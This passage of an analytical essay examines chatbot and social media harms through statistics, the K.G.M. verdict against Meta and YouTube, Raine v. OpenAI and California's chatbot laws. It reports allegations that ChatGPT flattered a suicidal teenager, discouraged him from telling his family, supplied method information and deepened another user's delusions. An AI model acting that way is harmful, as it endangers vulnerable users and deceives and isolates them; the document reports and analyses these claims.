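The link between revenue and heavy use may be stronger for other chatbots. Companion apps mainly sell attachment, and may charge extra for longer or more intimate conversations. A free chatbot that carries advertising earns more the longer people stay. A regulator could check this by asking each company what share of its revenue comes from its heaviest users, and how many of those users show signs of distress. Victoria already publishes such figures for gambling.

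### Benefits without a counterpart in gambling

Gambling provides entertainment, jobs and tax revenue, but operators of commercial games of chance make money only if the average player loses money. Browne and Rockloff conceded in 2017 that nobody had yet weighed the benefits to gamblers against the milder harms. Rockloff and others later tried to do this in Tasmania, and found that gambling probably left Tasmanians worse off overall.

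A chatbot company can make money while its customers benefit. Many people use chatbots to write software, translate a letter from a landlord or understand a diagnosis. Even some of the psychiatric patients in Denmark seemed to use them constructively, and a few of those patients may have had nobody else to talk to at night. Gambling offers few comparable benefits, so the case for reducing total use is strong for slot machines but much weaker for chatbots.

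A daily time limit on chatbots would interrupt a programmer at work as well as someone like Ms. A, who spent the night looking for her dead brother. Making the chatbot less likely to agree that he might be reachable would not affect the programmer. This is closer to a well-designed stake limit, because it restricts the dangerous feature and leaves the rest of the product alone. It could still deprive some lonely users of comfort, and the research on gambling includes no estimate of how much that comfort is worth.

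## Social media: small average effects and the K.G.M. verdict

Social media is more comparable to chatbots than gambling is when weighing benefits against harms, because many people use it to keep up friendships. Psychologists have argued for years about whether social media harms teenagers on average. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that it had harmed one young woman, known in court as K.G.M.

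### At most 0.4% of the variation

In 2019, the Oxford psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three surveys covering 355,358 people. There are many reasonable ways to analyse such data, depending on how researchers measure technology use and which differences between teenagers they adjust for, so a researcher could try several and publish only the most striking result. Orben and Przybylski used specification curve analysis, which *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance* describes as running all the possible models and reporting every result.

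Teenagers who used digital technology more had slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing*, the researchers said that knowing how long a teenager spends on devices would not help them much to predict the teenager's well-being. In *Improving Transparency*, Orben judged the effects "probably too small to warrant policy change".

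The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% means a correlation of about −0.06. Suppose well-being is scored from 0 to 100, and about two thirds of teenagers score within 15 points of the average. A teenager who uses technology more than 84% of other teenagers do would score about one point below a teenager with average use.

But a factor that explains little of the variation can still cause substantial harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 teenagers are heavy social media users. Ten of the heavy users (10%) are depressed, as are 45 of the other 900 (5%). Heavy use then explains only 0.43% of the variation in depression, because most heavy users are not depressed and most depressed teenagers are not heavy users. Yet heavy users have twice the risk. If heavy use causes the difference, five of the 55 cases, or 9%, would not have occurred without it. Smoking and lung cancer among the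 British civil servants in Marmot's commentary are a far more extreme example.

Orben's conclusion about policy therefore needs more support than the 0.4% provides. The figure could also be too high as a measure of harm, since unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

### Replies from Twenge and Haidt

Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, think the harm is much larger. *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (Twenge, Blake and colleagues, 2020) replied to a separate time-diary study in which Orben and Przybylski found no meaningful link between screen time and well-being. When Twenge's team, which included Haidt, plotted the main set of diary data, twice as many heavy users of social media as light users were depressed, and the pattern was clearest among girls. The team argued that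 six of Orben and Przybylski's decisions had made the link look weaker.

One of those decisions was to rely on a correlation that assumes a straight line. If equal numbers of teenagers were non-users, light users and heavy users, and their average well-being was 68, 72 and 68, the straight-line correlation would be zero, even though heavy users scored four points below light users. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* describes a milder version of this pattern in many studies. Non-users are slightly worse off than people who use technology for about an hour a day, and well-being then declines as use rises. The paper infers that the problem is heavy use, not digital media as such.

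The same paper raises two other objections to the small estimates. Several studies counted television, which has a weaker link with well-being. Some also adjusted for factors such as physical activity, which heavy use may reduce, so the adjustment could remove part of the effect.

These are good criticisms of the 0.4% figure, but they don't show that social media causes depression, since girls who are already depressed may go online to find company. The two sides' numbers also conflict less than their conclusions do. Heavy users can have double the rate of depression even if social media use explains only a tiny share of the variation among the same teenagers.

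Orben and Przybylski also argued that people's own estimates of their screen time match their diaries too poorly to be useful. Random errors in these estimates would make a real link look weaker. If teenagers' estimates correlated at 0.5 with their true use, a link that explained 1.6% of the variation would appear to explain 0.4%. But if unhappy teenagers overestimate their use more than others do, the errors would exaggerate the link.

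Comparing teenagers with one another also misses effects that a whole group of friends shares. If a girl's friends all spend the evening on Instagram, she may be lonely whether or not she joins them. A survey could find no difference between her and her friends even though Instagram had changed the evening for everyone. Rose's warning about a world in which everyone smokes applies here too.

### Trials of using less

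Randomised trials are better evidence of cause than surveys, however large, because they can account for the possibility that unhappiness causes heavy use. Researchers assign some people to cut down on social media and compare them with people who carry on as before. Chaput and Goldfield (2026), in *Why public health needs evidence-informed guidelines for social media use*, cite a 2025 meta-analysis of such trials by Burnell and colleagues as evidence that cutting down may bring psychological benefits.

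The trials have their own weaknesses. Participants know whether they have cut down, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. Someone who gives up Instagram for a few weeks while their friends keep using it may miss invitations and jokes, which would make the benefit look smaller than if everyone had stopped.

Australia's age limit offers a way around the second problem. The country now restricts social media for people under 16, so many groups of friends lose access together. Researchers could check whether the mental health of 15-year-olds improves relative to that of 17-year-olds, who can still use social media. Fifteen-year-olds who get past the age checks would make any effect look smaller.

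Chaput and Goldfield argue that governments need guidelines now, even without a precise estimate of the average effect, because exposure is widespread and starts early, and companies design the platforms to hold people's attention. They also think that teenagers, people with existing mental health problems and disadvantaged groups may be especially susceptible, so they combine a population strategy with the individual-vulnerability account's view of who is harmed. They want to preserve the benefits of social media, such as friendship and support, which an average can conceal.

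### Teenagers who felt better, worse or the same

Surveys continue to find small links. *Problematic Smartphone Use and Occupational Balance Among High School Students*, published in October 2026, found that problematic smartphone use explained at most 0.8% of the variation in any aspect of how well students balanced their daily activities. The paper adds that links between technology and well-being can vary from person to person.

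Beyens, Valkenburg and colleagues studied this variation by estimating a separate effect for each teenager. Over one week, they repeatedly asked the same teenagers how they felt and how they had been using social media. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* reports the results from 2,155 responses. After passive use, which mostly means looking without posting, 46% of the teenagers felt better, 10% felt worse and 44% felt no different.

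These shares are rough. If each teenager answered at least four times a day, there were fewer than 80 of them, and the 10% who felt worse were at most eight people. With 28 answers from each person, chance alone would give about a third of them a correlation stronger than 0.2, positive or negative. Statistical models can correct for some of this noise. A week of mood reports also can't reveal slower effects, since a boy may enjoy using his phone at night and still be miserable months later from lack of sleep.

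The study still gives good reason to doubt that one average describes everyone. The next table shows three ways that 1,000 imaginary teenagers could lose an average of one point on the 100-point scale. The last row uses the shares Beyens and colleagues found, but the effect sizes are invented.

| Pattern | Worse off | Better off | Unchanged | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight harm to everyone | 1,000 lose 1 point | 0 | 0 | −1 |
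| Severe harm to a few | 50 lose 20 points | 0 | 950 | −1 |
| Harm and benefit | 100 lose 14.6 points | 460 gain 1 point | 440 | −1 |

If a psychiatrist would worry about a loss of 10 points, the first row has no worrying cases, the second has 50 and the third has 100. Banning social media would raise the average by a point in all three. But in the third it would also make 460 teenagers slightly worse off, so removing only the features that hurt the 100 would be better.

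A large trial could partly distinguish these patterns by measuring the spread of people's scores, though researchers would still have to find out who was harmed. A loss of one point for everyone shifts the scores without spreading them. If the teenagers who are harmed are otherwise typical, the other two patterns would increase the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from 15 to between 15.6 and 15.7. Researchers would need roughly 3,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the one-point average loss, and 4,000 to 5,000 for the same chance of detecting the extra spread.

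### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

K.G.M., whom her lawyers called Kaley, was 20 at the time of trial and came from Chico, California. She said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine or 11 (reports differ), and was on social media "all day long" as a child. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), she told the jury she withdrew from friends and family and ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. She constantly compared herself with others and used filters to improve her appearance. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's looks.

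She sued Instagram's owner, Meta, and Google's YouTube, as well as TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. In the US, Section 230 generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design. They blamed endless feeds, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and beauty filters, and called the result a "digital casino". They also showed jurors internal Meta documents about attracting children, including one indicating that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's minimum age was 13.

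Meta relied on the individual-vulnerability account. Its lawyers pointed to K.G.M.'s medical records, which described emotional and physical abuse at home, and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that YouTube's lawyers talked more about their product. They compared YouTube to television and said that K.G.M. had averaged about a minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos.

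The therapists' silence is fairly weak evidence, because they may not have asked a teenager much about Instagram, just as psychiatric staff in Denmark didn't routinely ask about chatbots. YouTube's figure is a more direct reply, because it concerns how much K.G.M. used Shorts, one of the features she blamed. But Shorts began only in 2020, and she had been using YouTube since she was six.

### The "substantial factor" test

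The jury had to decide whether each company had been negligent and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing K.G.M.'s harm. Under California law, a substantial factor is, roughly, something that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm in more than a trivial way. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether social media was the only cause of her problems, or even the main one.

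The test fits Rothman's model quite well. Abuse at home and Instagram could both be component causes of the same depression, so proving the abuse doesn't rule out Instagram. In Rothman's sense, a necessary contributor to a particular case is a cause of it, although news reports often say K.G.M. did not have to prove that social media "caused" her struggles.

After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies liable. Ten of the 12 jurors consistently sided with K.G.M., one more than a California civil verdict requires. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube.

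The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Shares of responsibility have to add up to 100% so that a court can divide the damages, but shares of causation do not. If K.G.M. would have stayed well without either Instagram or the abuse, even with the other present, each accounts for all of her illness. The 70% therefore doesn't measure how much of her depression came from Instagram.

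Much of the verdict concerned the companies' conduct. Huamani and Ortutay report that jurors found both companies knew the design or operation of their platforms was dangerous to minors, or likely to be, and failed to warn adequately. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that jurors did not find Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credible. That may have affected the punitive damages, but his credibility doesn't show how many teenagers Instagram harms.

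### Appeals, settlements and a second trial

The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused requests for a new trial in early June 2026. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Their lawyers had asked throughout the trial whether the evidence included content that Section 230 protects. An appeal court could overturn the verdict on that ground without deciding anything about K.G.M.'s depression.

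A second Los Angeles trial, over similar claims from two teenagers with depression, anxiety and eating disorders, ended without a verdict. TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled first, and Snap settled on November 2, during jury selection, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

School districts have had less success. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims from four districts.

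State governments obtained much more money. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety. In August, a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for young people's treatment (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). Later that month, Meta settled with 47 states for more than $12 billion, rising to $17 billion over ten years if other companies settle related claims (Lecher, *Meta to pay $17 billion*, 2026).

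The New Mexico money helps people who are already unwell, while the settlement with the states changes the product for all young users. The Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) lists a "hard cap" on children's daily time, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on features such as like counts. Under the third pattern in the table, a time cap could slightly reduce many teenagers' enjoyment to protect a few, and hiding like counts would probably reduce it less.

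The settlement's size and terms are not evidence of the average effect, because even a small chance of an enormous penalty is a reason to settle. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that very unlikely.

### One person and the average

The 0.4% finding could not have decided K.G.M.'s case, because the same small average effect could arise in two ways. Social media might severely harm 50 teenagers in 1,000 and not affect the rest, in which case she could be one of the 50. Or it might harm all of them slightly, in which case something else probably caused most of her illness.

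A relative risk is more useful, but it doesn't settle the case either. In the earlier example of 1,000 teenagers, heavy use doubles the risk of depression, so half of the heavy users' cases would not have occurred without it. A civil jury has to decide what is more likely than not. If it knew only that someone was a depressed heavy user, the excess cases alone would put the probability that heavy use caused her depression at 50%. The probability would be higher if heavy use also made some of the other cases start earlier. The jury would need evidence about the particular person, such as when her symptoms began and whether they eased when she stopped.

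The effect of the abuse on this calculation depends on how the two causes combine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that abuse at home gives a girl a 30% risk of depression without heavy use of social media. If heavy use adds five percentage points, her risk becomes 35%, and heavy use accounts for one seventh of it. If heavy use doubles her risk to 60%, it accounts for half. Abuse makes Instagram a less likely contributor in the first case but not in the second. Meta's defence therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that heavy use adds to the risk from abuse instead of multiplying it.

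The verdict cannot settle the population effect either. Ten jurors believed that two products had contributed to one woman's illness, which is compatible with every row of the table. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending at the time. Even if every plaintiff were right, the lawsuits would provide a count of people harmed but not a rate, and they would leave out everyone social media had helped. People who sue are also an unusual group, much like the people who report chatbot harms to the Human Line Project.

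### Chatbots have no like counts

The same statistical lesson applies directly to chatbots. Researchers could copy Beyens and colleagues by asking chatbot users several times a day how they feel, and could use chat logs to check how they had used the chatbot. This would work for studying loneliness or mood, but at OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07%, a study of 80 typical users would have only about a 5% chance of including anyone with signs of psychosis or mania.

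The mechanism is mostly different for chatbots. K.G.M. compared herself with other people and waited for them to approve of her pictures. A chatbot such as ChatGPT doesn't show users their classmates' faces or count their likes, and much of the Meta settlement therefore has no obvious counterpart. Users can instead get approval from the chatbot, in private and at any hour, so limiting sycophancy is probably the nearest equivalent to hiding like counts.

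The effects of chatbots should be easier to study than those of social media because the conversation is one-to-one. A teenager who leaves Instagram may lose touch with friends who stay, and one who never joins may still suffer because everyone else has joined. Giving up ChatGPT doesn't cut anyone off from a group, and other people's conversations with it usually matter less to someone who doesn't use it. Trials that assign individuals at random are therefore more informative for chatbots, although they would still miss some effects, such as a friend who stops calling because he talks to a chatbot instead.

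The legal evidence also differs between social media and chatbot cases. K.G.M.'s jurors had to ignore the posts and videos she saw because other users had made them. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so plaintiffs have a stronger argument that Section 230 does not apply, and the replies are likely to be central to the case. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI has also pointed to the user's earlier difficulties, but the family can show the court the conversations.

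## Raine v. OpenAI: one death and two explanations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They blame the design of GPT-4o, while OpenAI's lawyers point to suicidal thoughts that Adam had for years before he used ChatGPT. What the public knows about his conversations comes mostly from the two sides' filings, which no trial has yet tested.

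### The parents' allegations

Matthew and Maria Raine's *Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims. Four allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly or failed to warn users about its dangers. The others are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and what Adam suffered before he died. The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, later added detail in the *First Amended Complaint*.

In that version, Adam starts using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry and chemistry homework. By late autumn he is telling it about his anxiety and that he finds the thought of suicide calming. The family alleges that ChatGPT validated these thoughts, claimed to know him better than his brother did, and discouraged him from letting his family find out. The family also alleges that it gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note.

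The lawyers blame features that every user of GPT-4o encountered, including its memory for personal details, humanlike manner, agreeableness and tendency to prolong conversations. They apply the population-level account to one person when they call Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

Edelson PC also alleges specific changes to OpenAI's written rules for its models. Until May 2024, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. Five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced this with an instruction to let users feel heard and to "never change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

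The timing fits the family's account, but it is a before-and-after comparison of one person. A boy whose depression was getting worse would probably have talked to ChatGPT more, and more often about self-harm, under either set of rules. The old refusals were also not obviously safer for everyone, since they may make a suicidal person feel dismissed. OpenAI's notoriously flattering update cannot have contributed to Adam's death, because the company released it on April 24, 13 days after he died.

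The allegation about OpenAI's own detector is harder to dismiss. Edelson PC says the detector flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that this triggered no intervention. A single flag is weak evidence that a user is suicidal, because few users are, but hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in 100, an ordinary user would have to send about 37,700 messages to get 377 flags. A novelist writing about suicide might get them faster, but a human reviewer could usually distinguish the novelist from a suicidal user.

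### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on November 25, 2025. Its lawyers called the death a tragedy but wrote that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Insurance Journal (2025). They said that Adam had told ChatGPT about several years of risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. He had also told ChatGPT that people around him had ignored him when he reached out to them.

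The lawyers also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. They noted that the terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. According to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, they accused him of trying to get around the safeguards and attributed the harm partly to the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

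Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts help to explain why he was at risk, but they don't rule out ChatGPT as a contributing cause. In Rothman's terms, his history, other people's silence and the chatbot's replies could all be component causes of the same death. The remark about obvious signs also counts against OpenAI, because if Adam's distress was obvious to the people around him, it should have been at least as obvious to a company whose software had flagged it 377 times.

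The 100 directions to seek help are better evidence for OpenAI because they concern what the chatbot did, but they have to be compared with the number of messages that called for such a response. If all of them came in reply to the 377 flagged messages, ChatGPT suggested help in a little over a quarter of those replies. Both numbers come from the parties, though, and some of the directions may have been replies to other messages. A chatbot could also recommend a helpline in one reply and do harm in the next.

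The full transcripts would settle some of this. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and says the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December, the company added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

### Thirty-three coordinated lawsuits

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated *Raine* with 11 other California cases against OpenAI and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases and has approved a joint team of lawyers to lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

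By December 1 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect 50 or more, and Swift wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) that the litigation could last years. No judge or jury appears to have decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

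The two sides disagree over whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI contends, a service. Under strict product liability, the family would not have to show that OpenAI was careless, only that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect contributed to the death. In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. A jury weighing dangers against benefits would also have to consider other users, including those the same design had comforted.

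### The eggshell-skull rule

American and English courts have long held that wrongdoers must take their victims as they find them. Someone who carelessly strikes a person with an eggshell-thin skull owes compensation for the fracture, even if most people would only have been bruised. Likewise, in Rothman and Greenland's example of the walker with poor balance, a negligent owner of the icy path would have to pay for the broken hip, even though a steadier walker might have stayed upright.

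If OpenAI was negligent and its negligence was a substantial factor in Adam's death, his earlier suicidal thoughts would not excuse the company. But the family must prove both of those things before the rule applies. The rule prevents a defendant from arguing that a healthier person would have survived, but OpenAI can still argue that Adam would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT.

Adam's history gives that argument some support. Very few people with suicidal thoughts die by suicide, but his low risk beforehand is not evidence that ChatGPT was involved, because the risk was also low for people who died without ever having used a chatbot.

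Earlier illness can also reduce damages. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors must compensate an unusually susceptible person in full, but not for a condition that person already had. If depression already kept someone off work two days a week, and a defendant's negligence then left them unable to work at all, they could recover for the other three days. After a death, the award depends partly on how long the person would otherwise have lived, and a serious illness may shorten that estimate.

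A jury could also reduce an award if it found Adam partly at fault. It might blame him for ignoring warnings, if it thought a 16-year-old in his condition could fairly have heeded them, but it could not blame him for being depressed. California also generally limits each defendant's payment for non-economic losses, such as the loss of a child's companionship, to that defendant's share of the fault. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to argue that other people were at fault, even if it expects to lose.

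The family faces a further difficulty because courts have often treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant is not liable for a resulting suicide if the person who died understood the act and could have controlled the impulse, but may be liable if the negligence made the impulse uncontrollable. Severe illness could help the family here by making it less plausible that Adam was in control.

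### What OpenAI could foresee

Negligence depends partly on whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm. If a company estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, it can't plausibly call such users unexpected, whatever its terms of use prohibit. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI owed a duty of care to all foreseeable users, including vulnerable ones, and could have foreseen that vulnerable users would turn to ChatGPT in a crisis.

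Either side can therefore use Adam's vulnerability in its argument. OpenAI can cite Adam's history as another explanation for his death. His parents can reply that OpenAI knew it had many users like him and should have designed ChatGPT with them in mind.

The 0.15% estimate is limited evidence in this case because OpenAI published it six months after Adam died, and the family must show what the company knew, or should have known, by April 2025. The 377 flags, if genuine, would be better evidence because they concern Adam himself.

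Knowing that some unidentified users are suicidal is different from knowing that a particular user is. OpenAI relies on a similar distinction in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. By contrast, Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), on behalf of an anonymous plaintiff, includes a claim of negligent entrustment, in which the user's known unfitness is part of the case against the company. The usual example of negligent entrustment is lending a car to someone you know is unfit to drive.

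Foreseeability alone may not create a legal duty to prevent a suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, the parents of a young man who died by suicide sued the pastors who counselled him. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the pastors had no legal duty to prevent his death, even though they knew he was at risk. It distinguished them from hospitals, which take charge of their patients. OpenAI could compare itself to the pastors. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT increased the risk to their son as well as failing to prevent his death, and people generally have a duty not to put others at greater risk.

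A company's reach also affects how much care is reasonable. Suppose a safety feature costs $50 million a year and prevents one death a year for every 10 million users. With a million users, the cost is $500 million per death prevented. With 800 million, it is $625,000, far below the $10 million or more that American regulators are typically willing to spend to prevent a death. The calculation leaves out any comfort that users lose because of the feature, a loss that grows with the number of users.

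### One case in six

If researchers established that using ChatGPT raised the risk of suicide by 20%, a relative risk of 1.2, one sixth of the suicides among users would be excess cases. On these statistics alone, the probability that ChatGPT caused any particular suicide would be about 17%, while a civil jury needs more than 50% to find causation. There is no evidence that 20% is the true figure.

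The table assumes that 1,000 users would have died in some period without the chatbot.

| Relative risk | Deaths with the chatbot | Excess deaths | Excess share | Families who could win on statistics alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,200 | 200 | 17% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1,500 | 500 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 60% | 2,500 |

At a relative risk of 1.2, the company would pay nothing for 200 extra deaths, while at 2.5 it would pay for all 2,500 deaths, including 1,000 that would have happened anyway. With about 1,400 suicides a week expected among ChatGPT's users, a 20% increase would mean some 14,600 extra deaths a year, and no family could win with statistics alone.

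In a 1995 case about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, a federal appeals court applying California law required statistical evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. A court could instead award every family one sixth of its losses, so that the total matched the harm, but courts rarely do this.

Governments can regulate a product or penalise a company without showing which deaths it caused, so they don't face the same obstacle. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026.

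Sander Greenland and James Robins have long objected to treating the excess share as the probability of causation. In *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000), they argue that the excess share can be far too low because it misses cases that the exposure only brought forward. If a chatbot hastened each of 1,000 deaths by a month, the yearly total would hardly change, so the relative risk would be close to 1 even though the chatbot had contributed to every death. Researchers can't tell from the relative risk how many such cases there are unless they know how the exposure works.

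Benefits to other users can hide harm in the same way. Suppose a chatbot prevents 100 of the 1,000 expected deaths and causes 300 others. The total is then 1,200 deaths and the relative risk is still 1.2, but the chatbot caused 25% of the deaths instead of 17%.

If the relative risk is a sound estimate of the chatbot's effect, one sixth is therefore the minimum probability for the average user who died, though not for every such user. Someone who asked ChatGPT for two recipes has a much lower probability. Adam's is probably higher than average, since Edelson PC says he was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day by March.

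The choice of comparison also matters. The Raines need only show that the alleged defects contributed to Adam's death, not that he would have been safer without a chatbot. Suppose the yearly suicide rate is 10 per 100,000 among people who don't use a chatbot, 9 among similar people who do, and would be 7 if they used a better-designed one. The existing chatbot then looks protective compared with no chatbot, but its relative risk compared with the better design is about 1.3. At least 22% of its users' suicides would be due to the design.

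Evidence about the individual can raise or lower these probabilities. A probability of one sixth means odds of 1 to 5, so the family would need further evidence that was more than five times as likely if ChatGPT had contributed as if it had not. Chat logs might provide it, for instance by showing that Adam changed his plans after particular replies. Logs showing that his plans were equally advanced before he confided in ChatGPT would help OpenAI. Few plaintiffs in cases about drugs or chemicals have had such a detailed record of the exposure.

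### Plaintiffs with and without a diagnosis

Some newer plaintiffs openly rely on an earlier diagnosis. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself. In what may be the same case, Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, which allegedly deepened them.

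A plaintiff like this can argue that his messages gave OpenAI notice of his condition, and can use the eggshell-skull rule to answer the claim that a healthy user would not have been harmed. OpenAI could reply that bipolar disorder causes mania without a chatbot. In the invented scenarios from earlier, though, a diagnosis can make the chatbot's involvement more likely. The excess share in scenario A is one sixth with or without a diagnosis, but in scenario B it is one half for vulnerable users and zero for everyone else. If scenario B is closer to the truth, a company strengthens the plaintiff's case by proving that he was vulnerable.

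Fortune (2025) reports that seven other lawsuits, from November 2025, blame ChatGPT for suicides and delusions even in people with no earlier mental health problems. The absence of such problems makes illness a less convincing alternative explanation, but it also makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. The company can also look for overlooked risk factors.

The lawyers who asked for the cases to be coordinated used both arguments. In a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's order, they wrote that chatbots can cause psychosis in "unsuspecting users" and that humanlike designs are "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users". Each claim could be true of different people. To justify hearing the cases together, the lawyers emphasised that all eight original plaintiffs blamed the same model, GPT-4o.

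Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His father told Focal News that the family had thought he was "totally safe". The family alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he wrote about suicide. If the family is right, retiring GPT-4o did not remove the danger, though a single death can't show whether it made such deaths less common.

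Two other lawsuits involve Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. According to Daily Journal (2026), a state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case concerns his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead. OpenAI can point to Soelberg's state of mind in both cases, but his vulnerability matters differently in each. Adams's death did not depend on her being psychologically vulnerable to the chatbot, and a warning addressed to vulnerable users would not necessarily have reached her.

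## Safety targets under each account: California's law and a recall proposal

Lawsuits like the Raines' assign responsibility after someone is harmed. A legislature can set rules beforehand, but it needs a safety target, a quantity that a developer or regulator tries to bring below or above a stated level. The target could be based on the number of good replies, safe conversations, harmed users per million or harmed users in total. A chatbot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. California has passed two laws on companion chatbots, and the law professor Gaia Bernstein has proposed a stricter system based on the regulation of medicines.

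### SB 243

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. The text, in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition doesn't require the maker to market the system as a companion, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

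An operator's main duty is to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it may not let its chatbot talk to anyone without one. Under the protocol, the chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must always give this notice, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

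From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. This number will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are suicidal, because the chatbot has more users, or because the company has made its detector more sensitive. A company could also double the count by showing the helpline number twice as often, even if this helped no one. The count could fall because the detector raises fewer false alarms, which may have made up most of its flags. The law limits the report to listed items, which don't include the number of users or the detector's error rate.

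### Adam's Law

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and that OpenAI supported it. SB 1119 keeps SB 243's crisis protocol for users of all ages but deletes the duties toward known minors. The deletion takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements start on July 1, so California will apparently have neither the old break reminders nor the new limits for six months.

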